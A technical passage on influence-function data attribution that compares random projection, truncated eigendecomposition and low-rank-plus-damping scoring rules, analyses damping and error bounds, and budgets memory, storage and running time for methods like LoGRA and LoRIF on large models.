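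The resulting subspace isn't exactly the top eigenspace, even if K-FAC is perfect. Suppose C_F has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, and C_B has 10, 1 and 0.1. Keeping the largest two from each gives the products 100, 50, 10 and 5. The four largest products are 100, 50, 10 and 10, but the second 10 comes from the smallest eigenvalue of C_F, which the input projection has discarded.

LoGRA-PCA uses K-FAC only to choose which directions to keep. Choe and colleagues compute the curvature within that subspace from the projected training gradients, so an inaccurate K-FAC eigenvalue doesn't enter the score.

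LoGRA-PCA did better than random projection on two image classifiers but relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the cause is their K-FAC implementation, which they designed for simple networks and which doesn't account for a transformer using the same weights at every token. If so, the chosen directions may not have been those of highest curvature. Another possible reason is that language-model spectra have heavy tails, so even the correct top eigenspace omits much of the spectrum. Choe and colleagues used random projection for their larger language models.

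A low-rank method can also avoid the Hessian entirely. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, sketch the table of influence scores, which has one row per query and one column per training example. They differentiate a weighted combination of query measurements back through the whole training run, which gives the same combination of the table's rows. They then estimate all the rows from fewer of these combinations than there are queries.

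### Why blind random projection is different

TRAK also reduces gradients with a random matrix, but Park and colleagues draw that matrix without using the curvature at any point. They multiply each gradient by a Gaussian matrix P with m rows and compute the score from the results:

score ≈ (Pq)ᵀ (PHPᵀ)⁻¹ (Pg)

H is their Gauss-Newton approximation, and PHPᵀ is the W in the Nyström formula with Ω = Pᵀ. Blind projection uses W but not Y, although Y is the part that aligns more closely with the top eigenvectors.

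With P = (1, 1, 1) and H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), PHPᵀ is 11.1. Unit gradients along the three eigenvectors all project to 1, so each gets a self-influence of 0.09. The correct undamped values are 0.1, 1 and 10. Gradients along different eigenvectors should have zero influence on each other, but they also get 0.09.

The random projection that Schioppa and colleagues tested had the same problem. The Hessian H maps most of each vector out of the subspace, and PHPᵀ loses that part. For a random unit vector v, the component of Hv along v is about the average eigenvalue, which is 0.00132 for the 11-million-parameter ResNet-18 that Klochkov and Liu measured. The largest eigenvalue, 270, contributes an average of 270²/11 million, or 0.0066, to the squared length of Hv, so the component along v accounts for less than 0.03% of that squared length. Another thousand random directions would capture only about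 0.01% more, leaving well over 99.9% outside the subspace.

PHPᵀ also keeps the upward shift from the small eigenvalues, which one can subtract when estimating only the largest eigenvalue. For ResNet-18 and m = 4,000, the shift could be as much as 3.6 if P is scaled to preserve the lengths of gradients. It acts like extra damping that the user didn't choose and would far exceed a δ of 0.01.

Park and colleagues justify the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves the dot products between a given set of vectors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that preserving dot products isn't enough, because a score also depends on the inverse of the projected curvature. They prove that without damping, blind projection preserves all scores between training gradients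 only if m is at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which for a large network is typically close to the number of training examples. When m is above this rank, a Gaussian projection gives exact scores, but when m is below it, even approximate accuracy isn't guaranteed.

Damping makes the requirement much weaker. An m proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε² is enough to keep the error below ε times the geometric mean of the two gradients' undamped self-influences. The projection can distort directions with curvature far below δ with little effect, because δ dominates their denominators. Hu and colleagues also prove that Gaussian projections can't do better than this in the worst case.

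Queries outside the training data introduce another error. Part of a query gradient may be perpendicular to every training gradient. That part should add nothing to the score, but it is no longer perpendicular after projection, so it changes the score. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

Hu and colleagues tested two digit classifiers and a small ResNet with 5,000 training examples. The error started to fall once m, the number of projected dimensions, was near the effective dimension, and an m of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough for the LDS to approach its best value. They recommend choosing the damping δ first, using a large m and a validation set, because heavy damping makes the projection more accurate but can remove useful curvature information. For ResNet-18 with δ = 5, the effective dimension is at most 2,900, so by their rule m would be at most 29,000 to 290,000.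 Blind projection may therefore need many more dimensions than a method that finds the eigenvectors, but it chooses them without HVPs.

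## Turning eigenpairs into scores: rank, damping and the remaining directions

Lanczos, Arnoldi and random sketches all give k eigenvalues of H and their eigenvectors. These determine the top eigenspace's contribution to the score, but not how to treat the other p − k directions, which are nearly all of them in a modern network. One option is to ignore those directions, and another is to assign them all the same small curvature δ. Given the same eigenpairs, the two options can rank the same training examples in opposite orders.

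### Two scoring rules

Let q_i = q·e_i and g_i = g·e_i be the components of the query and training gradients along the eigenvector e_i. Both options approximate the full damped score:

full score = Σ_i q_i g_i / (λ_i + δ)

Truncation keeps only the first k terms:

truncated score = Σ_{i≤k} q_i g_i / (λ_i + δ)

Schioppa and colleagues omit δ and divide by λ_i alone. This changes little as long as every kept eigenvalue is much larger than δ, but it means only the rank limits how flat the included directions can be.

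Low-rank plus damping keeps the same k terms and gives every other direction a weight of 1/δ:

score = Σ_{i≤k} q_i g_i / (λ_i + δ) + (1/δ) Σ_{i>k} q_i g_i

The last sum seems to require the missing eigenvectors, but it equals the ordinary dot product q·g minus its first k terms. The rule therefore simplifies to

score = (1/δ) [q·g − Σ_{i≤k} λ_i/(λ_i + δ) · q_i g_i]

which is the formula that LoRIF gets from the Woodbury identity. Truncation needs only k numbers per gradient, which is much of its appeal. Low-rank plus damping also needs q·g, so it requires the whole gradients or a compressed copy of them.

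### The error in each ignored direction

Suppose for now that H has no negative eigenvalues. The full score multiplies q_i g_i by 1/(λ_i + δ). Truncation replaces this weight with zero in every ignored direction, so its error there is

1/(λ_i + δ) ≤ 1/δ

and it comes close to 1/δ when the direction is nearly flat. Low-rank plus damping uses 1/δ instead, so its error is

1/δ − 1/(λ_i + δ) = λ_i/(δ(λ_i + δ)) ≤ λ_{k+1}/(δ(λ_{k+1} + δ))

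The inequality holds because the error grows with λ_i, and λ_{k+1} is the largest ignored eigenvalue.

In direction i, the error from low-rank plus damping is λ_i/δ times the error from truncation. It is a hundredth as large when the curvature λ_i is δ/100. The two errors are equal when λ_i is δ, and truncation is more accurate when λ_i is above δ. Computing more eigenvectors steadily lowers the error bound for low-rank plus damping, because λ_{k+1} falls, but the bound for truncation stays at 1/δ as long as any flat directions remain outside the top eigenspace.

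The error in a whole score is at most the weight error times the lengths of the two gradients' ignored parts. These lengths can be computed without further eigenvectors, since the squared length of the ignored part of g is ‖g‖² − Σ_{i≤k} g_i². The bounds assume accurate eigenvectors. Low-rank plus damping relies on this more heavily than truncation does, because truncation drops any part of a steep direction that the eigenvectors miss.

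### An example with four directions

Suppose a model's Hessian has eigenvalues 100, 10, 0.1 and 0.01, and the damping δ is 0.1. In the eigenbasis, the query gradient is (5, 2, 0.5, 0.2). Training example A has gradient (10, 2, 0, 0), which lies entirely in the two directions with the largest eigenvalues, and B has gradient (1, 1, 1, 1). The full damped scores are 0.90 for A and 4.57 for B, so B's score is about five times A's. The table shows how each rule approaches these values as the rank increases.

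| Rank | A, truncation | B, truncation | A, low-rank plus damping | B, low-rank plus damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 540 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 40.5 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.75 | 0.90 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 4.57 | 0.90 | 4.57 |

At rank 2, truncation ranks A above B, the reverse of the true order. It omits 2.5 of B's score from the third direction and 1.82 from the fourth. Low-rank plus damping gets the order right but overestimates B by 2.68. The third direction, whose eigenvalue equals δ, accounts for 2.5 of that error, and the fourth accounts for 0.18.

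The error bound is tight enough here to settle the ranking. The ignored part of B's gradient has length 1.41 and that of the query has length 0.54. With λ₃ = 0.1 the largest possible weight error is 5, so B's score of 7.25 is off by at most 5 × 1.41 × 0.54 ≈ 3.8 and must be at least 3.4. A's score is exact because A has no ignored part. With truncation, B's score is 0.25 and the error can be as large as 7.6, so the bound doesn't determine the order.

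At rank 1, low-rank plus damping also puts A first. The largest ignored eigenvalue is then 10, a hundred times δ, but the rule treats that direction as flat. The rule is a good approximation only once the top eigenspace includes every direction whose eigenvalue is well above δ.

Damping changes the full scores too. At δ = 1, they are 0.86 for A and 0.88 for B, and at δ = 10 they are 0.65 and 0.21, so A overtakes B. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that very heavy damping reduces the score to plain gradient similarity, and the dot product is 54 for A and 7.7 for B. Rank-2 truncation orders A and B correctly at δ = 10 but not at δ = 1 or δ = 0.1, so a test that validates truncation under heavy damping doesn't validate it under light damping.

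### A small error in the objective

Schioppa and colleagues defend truncation with two lemmas. Their Lemma 1 concerns the quadratic whose minimum gives the parameter change d after removing an example:

Q(d) = ½ dᵀHd − ε gᵀd

Q_k is the same quadratic with H restricted to its top k eigenvectors. They prove that

0 ≤ Q(d) − Q_k(d) ≤ ½ |λ_{k+1}| ‖d‖²

and that an error of size a along e_{k+1} raises Q above its minimum by ½a²λ_{k+1}. From this they conclude that errors in flatter directions matter less.

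The lemma bounds the value of the objective at a given d, but the score depends on which d minimises it. The proof compares only the quadratic terms, so it implicitly keeps the linear term −εgᵀd the same in Q and Q_k. Q_k has no curvature outside the top eigenspace, so if g has any component there, Q_k is unbounded below and has no minimum. Truncation requires restricting d to the top eigenspace, which also removes part of the linear term, and the bound doesn't cover that change.

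The statement about an error of size a is correct, but the size of the error from truncation depends on λ_i. Without damping, truncation discards the entire movement along e_i, which is εg_i/λ_i. Substituting this for a shows that Q rises by ε²g_i²/(2λ_i). For a typical gradient, g_i² is about λ_i, so dropping a direction raises Q by about ε²/2 however flat that direction is.

A tiny rise in Q can come with a sizeable error in the score, because an error of a along e_i changes the predicted measurement by q_i a, whatever the curvature. In the four-direction example, an error of 1 along the flattest direction raises Q by only 0.005 but changes the prediction by 0.2. Choe and colleagues similarly object that earlier theory covers only quantities loosely related to influence, such as the variance of the inverse-Hessian product.

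They use that variance in Lemma 2 to justify leaving out the flat directions because of noise. Let y = H⁻¹g be the exact answer, and suppose sampling noise changes the Hessian to H + E, where E has mean zero. The noisy answer y + r satisfies (H + E)(y + r) = g. Dropping the small product Er gives r ≈ −H⁻¹Ey, so the error along e_i is approximately −(Ey)·e_i/λ_i. If (Ey)·e_i has the same standard deviation s in every direction, the variance of the answer along e_i is approximately s²/λ_i².

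However, the true component of y along e_i is g_i/λ_i, which has the same denominator, so the curvature cancels and the signal-to-noise ratio is |g_i|/s. Setting a component to zero lowers the expected squared error only if |g_i| is smaller than s. Flat directions often satisfy this, since g_i is typically about √λ_i, but a larger sample reduces s and leaves fewer directions worth dropping. The derivation is also least reliable in the flattest directions, which are the main candidates for dropping, because Er is no longer negligible once the noise is as large as λ_i.

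Damping also limits the noise, by replacing λ_i with λ_i + δ in the denominator. Low-rank plus damping limits it further because it never uses an estimated curvature in the ignored directions. Lemma 2 therefore supports low-rank plus damping at least as well as it supports truncation. In an experiment by Schioppa and colleagues on their smallest network, truncated scores of high enough rank found mislabeled digits better than scores from the exact Hessian did. They attribute this to eigenvalues close to zero in the exact matrix. Damping would also have limited the effect of those eigenvalues, so this result too supports low-rank plus damping at least as well as it supports truncation.

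### Damping as soft truncation

Choe and colleagues offer a defence that concerns the score itself. They write each gradient component as a multiple of √λ_i, so that g_i = c_i√λ_i for the training example and q_i = b_i√λ_i for the query. The full damped score becomes

full score = Σ_i [λ_i/(λ_i + δ)] · b_i c_i

They use the empirical Fisher in place of H, so g_i² averages λ_i and c_i² averages 1 in every direction. They assume the same for b_i² because their queries are texts the model generated, whose gradients should resemble training gradients. A query from an unfamiliar source may have much larger components in the flat directions.

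Since b_i and c_i have the same typical size in every direction, the factor in square brackets determines how much each direction contributes. It is 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 100δ, 0.5 for δ and 0.01 for δ/100. Damping therefore acts as a soft truncation, and Choe and colleagues present projection onto a few directions as a hard version.

Stopping an iterative solver early has a similar effect. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) gives the sum that such a solver computes. After T steps of size η, the weight along e_i is

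(1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^T) / λ_i

After T steps of size η, the weight on direction i is close to 1/λ_i where the curvature is steep and about ηT where it is flat. A thousand steps of size 0.01 therefore cap the weight at 10, as damping of δ = 0.1 does. Wang and colleagues warn that this implicit damping mostly affects low-curvature directions.

Soft and hard truncation agree closely in any single direction whose eigenvalue is far above or far below δ, but their totals can differ widely because a factor of 0.01 in each direction adds up over millions of directions.

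### Effective dimension

Self-influence shows how large the total can be. If the query is the training example itself, b_i c_i becomes c_i², which averages 1. The average self-influence is then

effective dimension = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + δ)

Truncation keeps the first k terms of this sum. Low-rank plus damping also keeps them and replaces each later term with λ_i/δ.

A histogram of a spectrum with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 10,000 of 0.01 has an obvious gap after the tenth eigenvalue, so 10 looks like the natural rank.

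| δ | Exact average self-influence | Truncation at rank 10 | Share that truncation keeps | Low-rank plus damping at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,010 | 9.99 | 0.2% | 10,010 |
| 1 | 108.1 | 9.09 | 8% | 109.1 |
| 100 | 1.909 | 0.909 | 48% | 1.909 |

At δ = 0.01, low-rank plus damping gives twice the correct value because the ignored eigenvalues are as large as δ. The average it gives is at most 1 + λ_{k+1}/δ times the correct one, and this factor is 1.01 in the second row.

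No choice of δ can raise truncation's share of the average self-influence above the top eigenspace's share of the trace, which is 100 out of 200 here, or 50%. Truncation's share approaches this limit under heavy damping, which gives all directions nearly equal weight. Lighter damping favours flat directions and lowers the share. For the Mistral model that Klochkov and Liu measured, the top 50 directions hold less than half of the trace, so truncation at rank 50 would lose more than half of the average self-influence at any damping.

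Truncation distorts scores between unrelated examples less than it distorts self-influence, because the terms in these scores have random signs and largely cancel. For two independently drawn gradients, the score has mean zero and its variance is the sum of the squared factors, Σ(λ_i/(λ_i + δ))². In the second row of the table, the ten steep directions add 8.26 to this variance and the 10,000 flat ones add 0.98. Truncated scores would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the full ones, even though truncation keeps only 8% of self-influence. At δ = 0.01, the correlation would be 0.06.

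Truncated scores can have a correlation of 0.95 with the full scores and still miss the most relevant examples. Suppose the query is an exact copy of one training example. At δ = 1, the full score of that example is about 108, while scores of unrelated examples have a standard deviation of 3.0, so the copy is 36 standard deviations above the rest. With truncation, its score is about 9.1 and the standard deviation is 2.9, which puts it only about three standard deviations above. If the scores are roughly normal, around 800 out of a million unrelated examples would outrank it. The copy's score falls this far because the evidence that two examples share unusual details is spread over many flat directions, each of which contributes too little to notice alone.

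### Choosing the rank and damping together

It makes sense to choose δ first, because it defines the score that the eigenpairs are meant to approximate, and then to choose the rank from the spectrum. With low-rank plus damping, requiring λ_{k+1} to be at most δ/10 keeps every weight within 10% of its correct value. The table shows what this requires if the eigenvalues fall as i^(−0.96), the rate Meterez and colleagues measured for the Gauss-Newton matrix of a language model.

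| δ as a multiple of the largest eigenvalue | Rank needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 121 |
| 0.01 | about 1,300 |
| 0.001 | about 14,700 |

The range is plausible. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) scales δ by the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue and tries multiples from 0.001 to 10 on a toy network. Someone with memory for 100 eigenvectors would need a δ of about 12% of the largest eigenvalue, which is heavy damping. A smaller δ would make the weights just outside the top eigenspace more than 10% too large, though the ranking might not change.

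Li and colleagues put a number on how little each weak direction matters under low-rank plus damping. In LoRIF, λ_i is the sum of all the training gradients' squared components along direction i, so no single component can exceed √λ_i. Multiplying this by the weight error shows that ignoring the curvature in one direction changes a score by at most

‖q‖ · λ_i^(3/2) / (δ(λ_i + δ))

When λ_i is well below δ, reducing it a hundredfold shrinks this limit a thousandfold. The result holds for any query, but it limits each direction separately, so the total across directions could still be large. In practice, they recommend increasing the rank k until the scores stop improving or k reaches the memory limit.

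Doubling the rank and seeing whether the order of examples changes is an informative check for low-rank plus damping, where extra eigenvectors correct weights that are already roughly right. For truncation, an unchanged order can be misleading. In the four-direction example, A is still ahead of B at rank 2, and the order flips only at rank 3. In a real network, the next hundred directions may add little while millions of flat ones are still left out.

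Common rules for setting δ give very different values. Choe and colleagues use a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue. Over the whole ResNet-18 that Klochkov and Liu measured, a tenth of the mean would be 0.00013. Setting δ to between 0.001 and 10 times the largest eigenvalue, which is 270, gives values from 0.27 to 2,700. The trace limits the effective dimension to at most 5.4 at δ = 2,700, but it gives no useful limit at δ = 0.00013, where most of the 11 million directions could be active.

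Setting δ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue is risky when the rank is low. If half of the trace lies outside a small top eigenspace, the average ignored eigenvalue is about 5δ. The damped low-rank approximation then gives a direction with that eigenvalue six times its proper weight. This may explain why Li and colleagues follow the rule for LoGRA but not for LoRIF. For LoRIF they average only the top eigenvalues, which makes δ larger. Their released code instead uses half of the mean over all eigenvalues, because they found it more stable when the rank changes.

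The code also offers a "tail correction", which treats all the ignored directions as having the same curvature. One simple version adds the average ignored eigenvalue, computed from the trace, to δ outside the top eigenspace. In the four-direction example the ignored eigenvalues average 0.055, so the weight on those directions becomes 1/0.155 instead of 1/0.1. B's score at rank 2 falls from 7.25 to 4.76, close to the correct 4.57.

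A value of δ that works with one approximation may fail with another. In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) found that almost any sufficiently small δ worked reasonably well with K-FAC, while TRAK was much more sensitive and often failed when δ was too small. They note that tuning δ against retrained models is rarely practical because it requires many training runs. K-FAC estimates a curvature for every direction, so δ only has to prevent division by zero. In low-rank plus damping, δ also serves as the curvature for every direction outside the computed eigenpairs. With the 10⁻⁸ they used as a default in one comparison, each of those directions would get a weight of 100 million.

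### What to do with negative eigenvalues

Negative eigenvalues invalidate the error bounds. If an ignored direction has an eigenvalue of −0.9δ, its full damped weight is 10/δ, ten times the 1/δ that the damped low-rank approximation assigns. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that eigenvalues can be zero or negative in practice and that one then has to add a small constant. This works for zeros, but adding 0.1 to an eigenvalue of −0.1 produces a zero eigenvalue, which damping is meant to prevent.

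The options differ most for a steep negative direction. The table gives the weight that each one assigns to an eigenvalue of −4.

| Treatment | Weight with δ = 1 | Weight with δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add δ and keep the sign | −0.33 | 1.00 |
| Set the weight to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Use the absolute value, 1/(4 + δ) | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Omit the eigenpair from low-rank plus damping | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A negative weight makes no sense for self-influence, since it implies that removing an example lowers the loss on that example. Raising δ to 5 makes the weight positive, but five times that of a perfectly flat direction.

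Schioppa and colleagues set the negative directions of their Vision Transformer to zero. Under truncation, deleting the eigenpairs does this. Under low-rank plus damping, deleting an eigenpair instead gives its direction the maximum weight, because the rule then treats the direction as flat. Removing the direction completely requires keeping its eigenvector and subtracting q_i g_i/δ from the score.

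Taking the absolute values of the eigenvalues is safer. Every weight is then positive for any δ above zero, directions with large curvature get small weights whether that curvature is positive or negative, and the error bounds hold again with |λ_i| in place of λ_i. But the result no longer approximates the inverse of the actual Hessian, so it can't be interpreted directly as the effect of removing an example.

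Using the Gauss-Newton matrix from the start avoids the problem but drops the residual R. Mlodozeniec and colleagues explain that there is more than one such matrix, depending on where one splits the computation from parameters to loss. Splitting it between the network and the loss function gives G as defined earlier, which equals the Hessian if the network is linear in its parameters. Splitting it just before the final logarithm gives the empirical Fisher, which equals the Hessian only under the stricter condition that the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the parameters. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues. In their tests, G gave slightly better scores than the empirical Fisher.

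G is therefore the best default for most networks. Taking absolute values of the eigenvalues is a reasonable fallback for someone who already has eigenpairs of H, and dropping negative directions is defensible when there are few of them and their eigenvalues are small in magnitude.

### Summed and averaged losses

The value of δ depends on how one scales the loss. H comes from the average loss over the n training examples, but some methods use the sum, which multiplies every eigenvalue by n. To keep the balance between curvature and damping, δ has to grow by the same factor:

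(nH + nδI)⁻¹ = (1/n)(H + δI)⁻¹

All scores then shrink by a factor of n, and the ranking stays the same. With 50,000 examples, a δ of 0.01 for the averaged loss corresponds to 500 for the summed loss. Using 0.01 for the summed loss would be equivalent to using 0.0000002 for the averaged loss.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues divide TRAK's damping by the dataset size for this reason before comparing it with their own. LoRIF and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also sum over examples. The latter replaces the inverse Hessian with random variations of the parameters around the trained model. Its δ corresponds to the strength of a pull back towards the trained parameters, and a fixed δ has less effect as the dataset grows.

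The right δ also depends on how the loss is scaled within each example. Summing the loss over the 512 tokens of a text instead of averaging it makes the loss, H and G 512 times larger, so δ should be 512 times larger too. The empirical Fisher multiplies each gradient by itself, so its eigenvalues grow by a factor of 512², or about 262,000, and δ should grow by the same factor. Setting δ to a fixed fraction of the mean or largest eigenvalue makes these adjustments automatically.

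## Budgeting memory, time and storage

In practice, memory often limits the rank before the spectrum does. Every basis vector and eigenvector has one entry per parameter, so a few dozen of them can exceed a GPU's memory, but the numbers stored for each training example can shrink to a few bytes. It therefore helps to budget separately for the working basis, the kept eigenvectors, the projected training gradients and the queries.

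### The four costs

Let p be the number of parameters, m the number of Lanczos or Arnoldi steps, k the rank and n the number of training examples. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes.

| Cost | Formula | 300 million parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working basis, m = 200 | 4mp bytes | 240 GB | 6.4 TB |
| Kept eigenvectors, k = 10 | 4kp bytes | 12 GB | 320 GB |
| Projected training gradients, k = 10 | 4kn bytes | 40 bytes per example | 40 bytes per example |
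| One query, k = 10 | one projected gradient, then kn multiplications | 10 per example | 10 per example |

The working basis is the largest item, but it is needed only until the Ritz vectors are ready. The kept eigenvectors must be stored for as long as new queries arrive, because each query's gradient has to be projected onto them. The storage for the projected training gradients doesn't depend on model size, and for 100 million examples it is only 4 GB. Raising k from 10 to 100 multiplies everything except the basis by ten.

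A restarted iteration that holds 2k vectors shrinks the basis to 24 GB for the smaller model, as does a random sketch with 20 columns. Using fewer parameters also shrinks the basis. For the last layers of a ResNet-18, which have 8.9 million parameters, 500 basis vectors take only 18 GB.

The basis needs 32-bit numbers to stay orthogonal, but the finished eigenvectors can be rounded to bfloat16, which halves their size and rotates each one by only about 0.1 degrees. For an eigenvector with curvature 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this rotation adds roughly 2% to the self-influence of a gradient along it under low-rank plus damping.

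### When the vectors no longer fit on one device

A GPU that holds the model and k eigenvectors in 32-bit numbers needs 4(k + 1)p bytes, not counting intermediate results. With 80 GB and k = 10, the model can have at most 1.8 billion parameters. With k = 100, the limit is about 200 million, or about 100 million if the GPU must also hold the 200-vector basis.

Choe and colleagues reported in 2024 that Arnoldi and TRAK both ran out of memory on billion-parameter models, even on 80 GB A100 GPUs. The formulas predict this, since even the smallest of these models, Pythia-1.4B, would need 1.1 TB for 200 basis vectors and 56 GB for just ten eigenvectors.

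The basis doesn't have to be on the GPU, though. Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 steps on their 300-million-parameter Vision Transformer with a 4-core TPUv2. The TPU has 32 GB of memory, so most of the 240 GB basis was presumably in the host computer's memory.

The vectors can also be stored on disk, but they then have to be read back repeatedly. Full reorthogonalisation reads one earlier vector at the first step, two at the second and so on, for a total of 20,100 vector reads over 200 steps, or 24 TB for the 300-million-parameter model. At about 3 GB per second, the speed of the solid-state drive in the LoRIF experiments, this takes just over two hours. For 8 billion parameters it takes 60 hours. A second pass of reorthogonalisation doubles both times.

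The next obstacle is the memory needed for the HVPs. Each one requires holding at least the parameters, the input vector and the result on the device, which together take 96 GB for 8 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers. Larger models require lower precision or splitting the model over several GPUs.

### Projecting gradients in forward mode

To score an example, we need its gradient's component along each eigenvector, g·e_i, which is the rate at which the example's loss changes as the parameters move along e_i. Forward-mode differentiation computes this number, called a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), without producing g. It runs the network once, computing each intermediate value together with that value's rate of change.

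For the loss θ₁²θ₂ at θ = (3, 2) and the direction e = (0.6, 0.8), the first step squares θ₁, giving 9 with a rate of change along e of 2 × 3 × 0.6 = 3.6. The second step multiplies by θ₂, giving 18 with a rate of 3.6 × 2 + 9 × 0.8 = 14.4. Computing the full gradient, (12, 9), and taking its dot product with e also gives 14.4.

The saving is largest when many examples go through the network together. Separate gradients for 512 examples of the 300-million-parameter model would take 614 GB, whereas a JVP returns one number per example. Forward mode also has no backward pass, so it doesn't have to store the network's intermediate values. In translation experiments, Schioppa and colleagues could process 512 examples at once in forward mode, but only 64 with a baseline that needed backpropagation.

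Forward mode takes longer as the number of eigenvectors grows, because each one needs its own JVP. Counting matrix multiplications gives a rough comparison. The forward pass multiplies each layer's input by its weights once, and the backward pass adds two multiplications of the same size, so a full gradient takes three per layer. In forward mode, each direction adds two multiplications to the forward pass, so k projected components take 1 + 2k per layer. The two methods do the same amount of work at k = 1, and forward mode does seven times as much at k = 10.

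Projecting a gradient after a backward pass adds little computation by comparison. At rank k, it takes k multiplications per parameter for the whole example, while the backward pass processes every token. By this count, projection for a 512-token text takes longer than backpropagation only above a rank of about 1,500, although Choe and colleagues warn that it usually takes longer at useful ranks.

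Measured times can differ considerably from what multiplication counts suggest. On a convolutional network with 800,000 parameters and a tenth of MNIST, Schioppa and colleagues took 5 seconds to compute self-influence from full gradients. Forward mode took 0.2 seconds with ten eigenvectors and 1.9 seconds with 100, so if this trend continued, it would become slower than full gradients at about 260. Forward mode is probably faster on small networks because computing separate gradients for a few images at a time underuses the GPU. With long texts and large models, a single example keeps the GPU busy, so the multiplication count is likely to be a better guide than these timings.

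Forward mode can also use one eigenvector at a time. One processes the whole dataset with e₁, stores one number per example, and then loads e₂. The device holds only the parameters and one eigenvector, which together take 64 GB for 8 billion parameters in 32-bit numbers. But one must repeat the forward pass for each of the k eigenvectors, which raises the work from 1 + 2k to 3k multiplications per layer.

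The eigenvectors still have to be stored, whereas TRAK can regenerate entries of its random projection matrix from a seed as needed. Choe and colleagues argue that Arnoldi solves the memory problem only for gradients and TRAK only for the projection matrix. Users therefore have to use low ranks, which make the scores less accurate, and small batches, which waste GPU time.

### Caching the projected gradients

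The training components g_i in the truncated score don't depend on the query, so we can compute them once for the whole training set and save them. For a new query, we project its gradient, divide each component by λ_i + δ, and take a dot product of length k with every saved row. With 100 million examples and k = 10, this means doing a billion multiplications and reading 4 GB, which takes little more than a second even from disk.

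Without a low-rank approximation, caching the full vector H⁻¹g for each of 100 million examples would take 120 petabytes of storage for the 300-million-parameter model.

If every λ_i + δ is positive, one can also divide both the query and training components by √(λ_i + δ), which makes the score a plain dot product. Ordinary vector-search software can then find the top examples without checking every row. Captum's *Influential Examples* describes this design for TracIn, a method that adds up gradient dot products over saved checkpoints. The library computes one vector per training example in advance and puts these vectors in a nearest-neighbour index. Saving the unscaled components instead lets one change δ without another pass over the data.

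A cache belongs to one set of parameters. After further training, the gradients and the eigenvectors are both out of date.

The 40 bytes per example are enough only for truncation, because low-rank plus damping also requires q·g. For a large model, storage is therefore one factor in choosing between the two scoring rules.

### Running times for Arnoldi

The published running times for Arnoldi on large transformers date from 2021, when Schioppa and colleagues ran 200 steps on a translation model in 139 minutes. A Vision Transformer with 300 million parameters took them 15 hours on one 4-core TPUv2, or four and a half minutes per step. The time grew linearly with the number of parameters, so a model with 8 billion would take around 400 hours on the same hardware.

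Scoring took additional time. With ten eigenvectors and batches of 2,048, a 16-core TPUv2 computed self-influence for 2.2 million sentence pairs per hour. At that rate, the full collection of 100 million would take about 45 hours. Twenty eigenvectors would roughly double the time. Current accelerators are much faster, so these figures are a better guide to relative than absolute running times.

Schioppa and colleagues say that Arnoldi is three to four orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA, the iterative solver that Koh and Liang used, but this compares only scoring times. On the 800,000-parameter network, LiSSA took 4,900 seconds with ten iterations. Arnoldi took 0.2 seconds, after 353 seconds spent finding the eigenvectors, so it was 14 times faster for a single scoring run. TracIn with ten checkpoints took 42 seconds per run and needed no eigenvectors, so Arnoldi takes less total time only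 with nine or more runs. Larger datasets favour Arnoldi, because the time to find the eigenvectors doesn't grow with the number of examples.

### Compressed gradients for larger models

LoGRA's separate input and output projections need far less memory than a single large projection. Suppose we want to reduce the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 4,096 numbers. A single projection matrix would have 4,096 rows and 16.8 million columns and take 275 GB. LoGRA uses two matrices that reduce each side from 4,096 to 64, and together they take 2 MB. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one large matrix per layer would take about 128 TB in total, and LoGRA's matrices would take about 1 GB.

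The saving depends on choosing directions that split into an input part and an output part. The exact eigenvectors of H generally don't split this way, so they can't be stored in the same form.

In the 2024 tests on Llama3-8B-Instruct, one A100 processed 4,696 tokens per second, so a billion-token dataset takes about 59 hours. The compressed gradients filled 3.5 TB. Scoring them against 256 queries takes less than two hours, compared with 11,300 hours for EK-FAC, which recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. At the cloud prices Choe and colleagues quote, the EK-FAC run would cost about $45,000, while storing the compressed gradients costs about $75 a month.

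LoRIF reduces the size of the stored gradients further. After the two-sided projection, a layer's gradient is a matrix with d₁ columns and d₂ rows, and LoRIF approximates it by a product of two thin matrices of rank c. Storing these takes c(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of d₁d₂, which is 480 instead of 36,864 when d₁ = 96, d₂ = 384 and c = 1.

The table gives the 2026 measurements by Li and colleagues. They used one H200 GPU with 141 GiB of memory, except when computing the gradients of the 70-billion-parameter model, for which they used two. A batch is 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for the other models.

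| Model and training examples | Method | Stored gradients | Preprocessing | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | LoGRA | 36 GiB | 16 min | 16 s |
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | LoRIF | 4 GiB | 18 min | 3 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoGRA | 1,639 GiB | 68 h | 782 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, smaller | 81 GiB | 68 h | 36 s |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, larger | 647 GiB | 72 h | 470 s |
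| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoGRA | 1,815 GiB | 180 h | 1,088 s |
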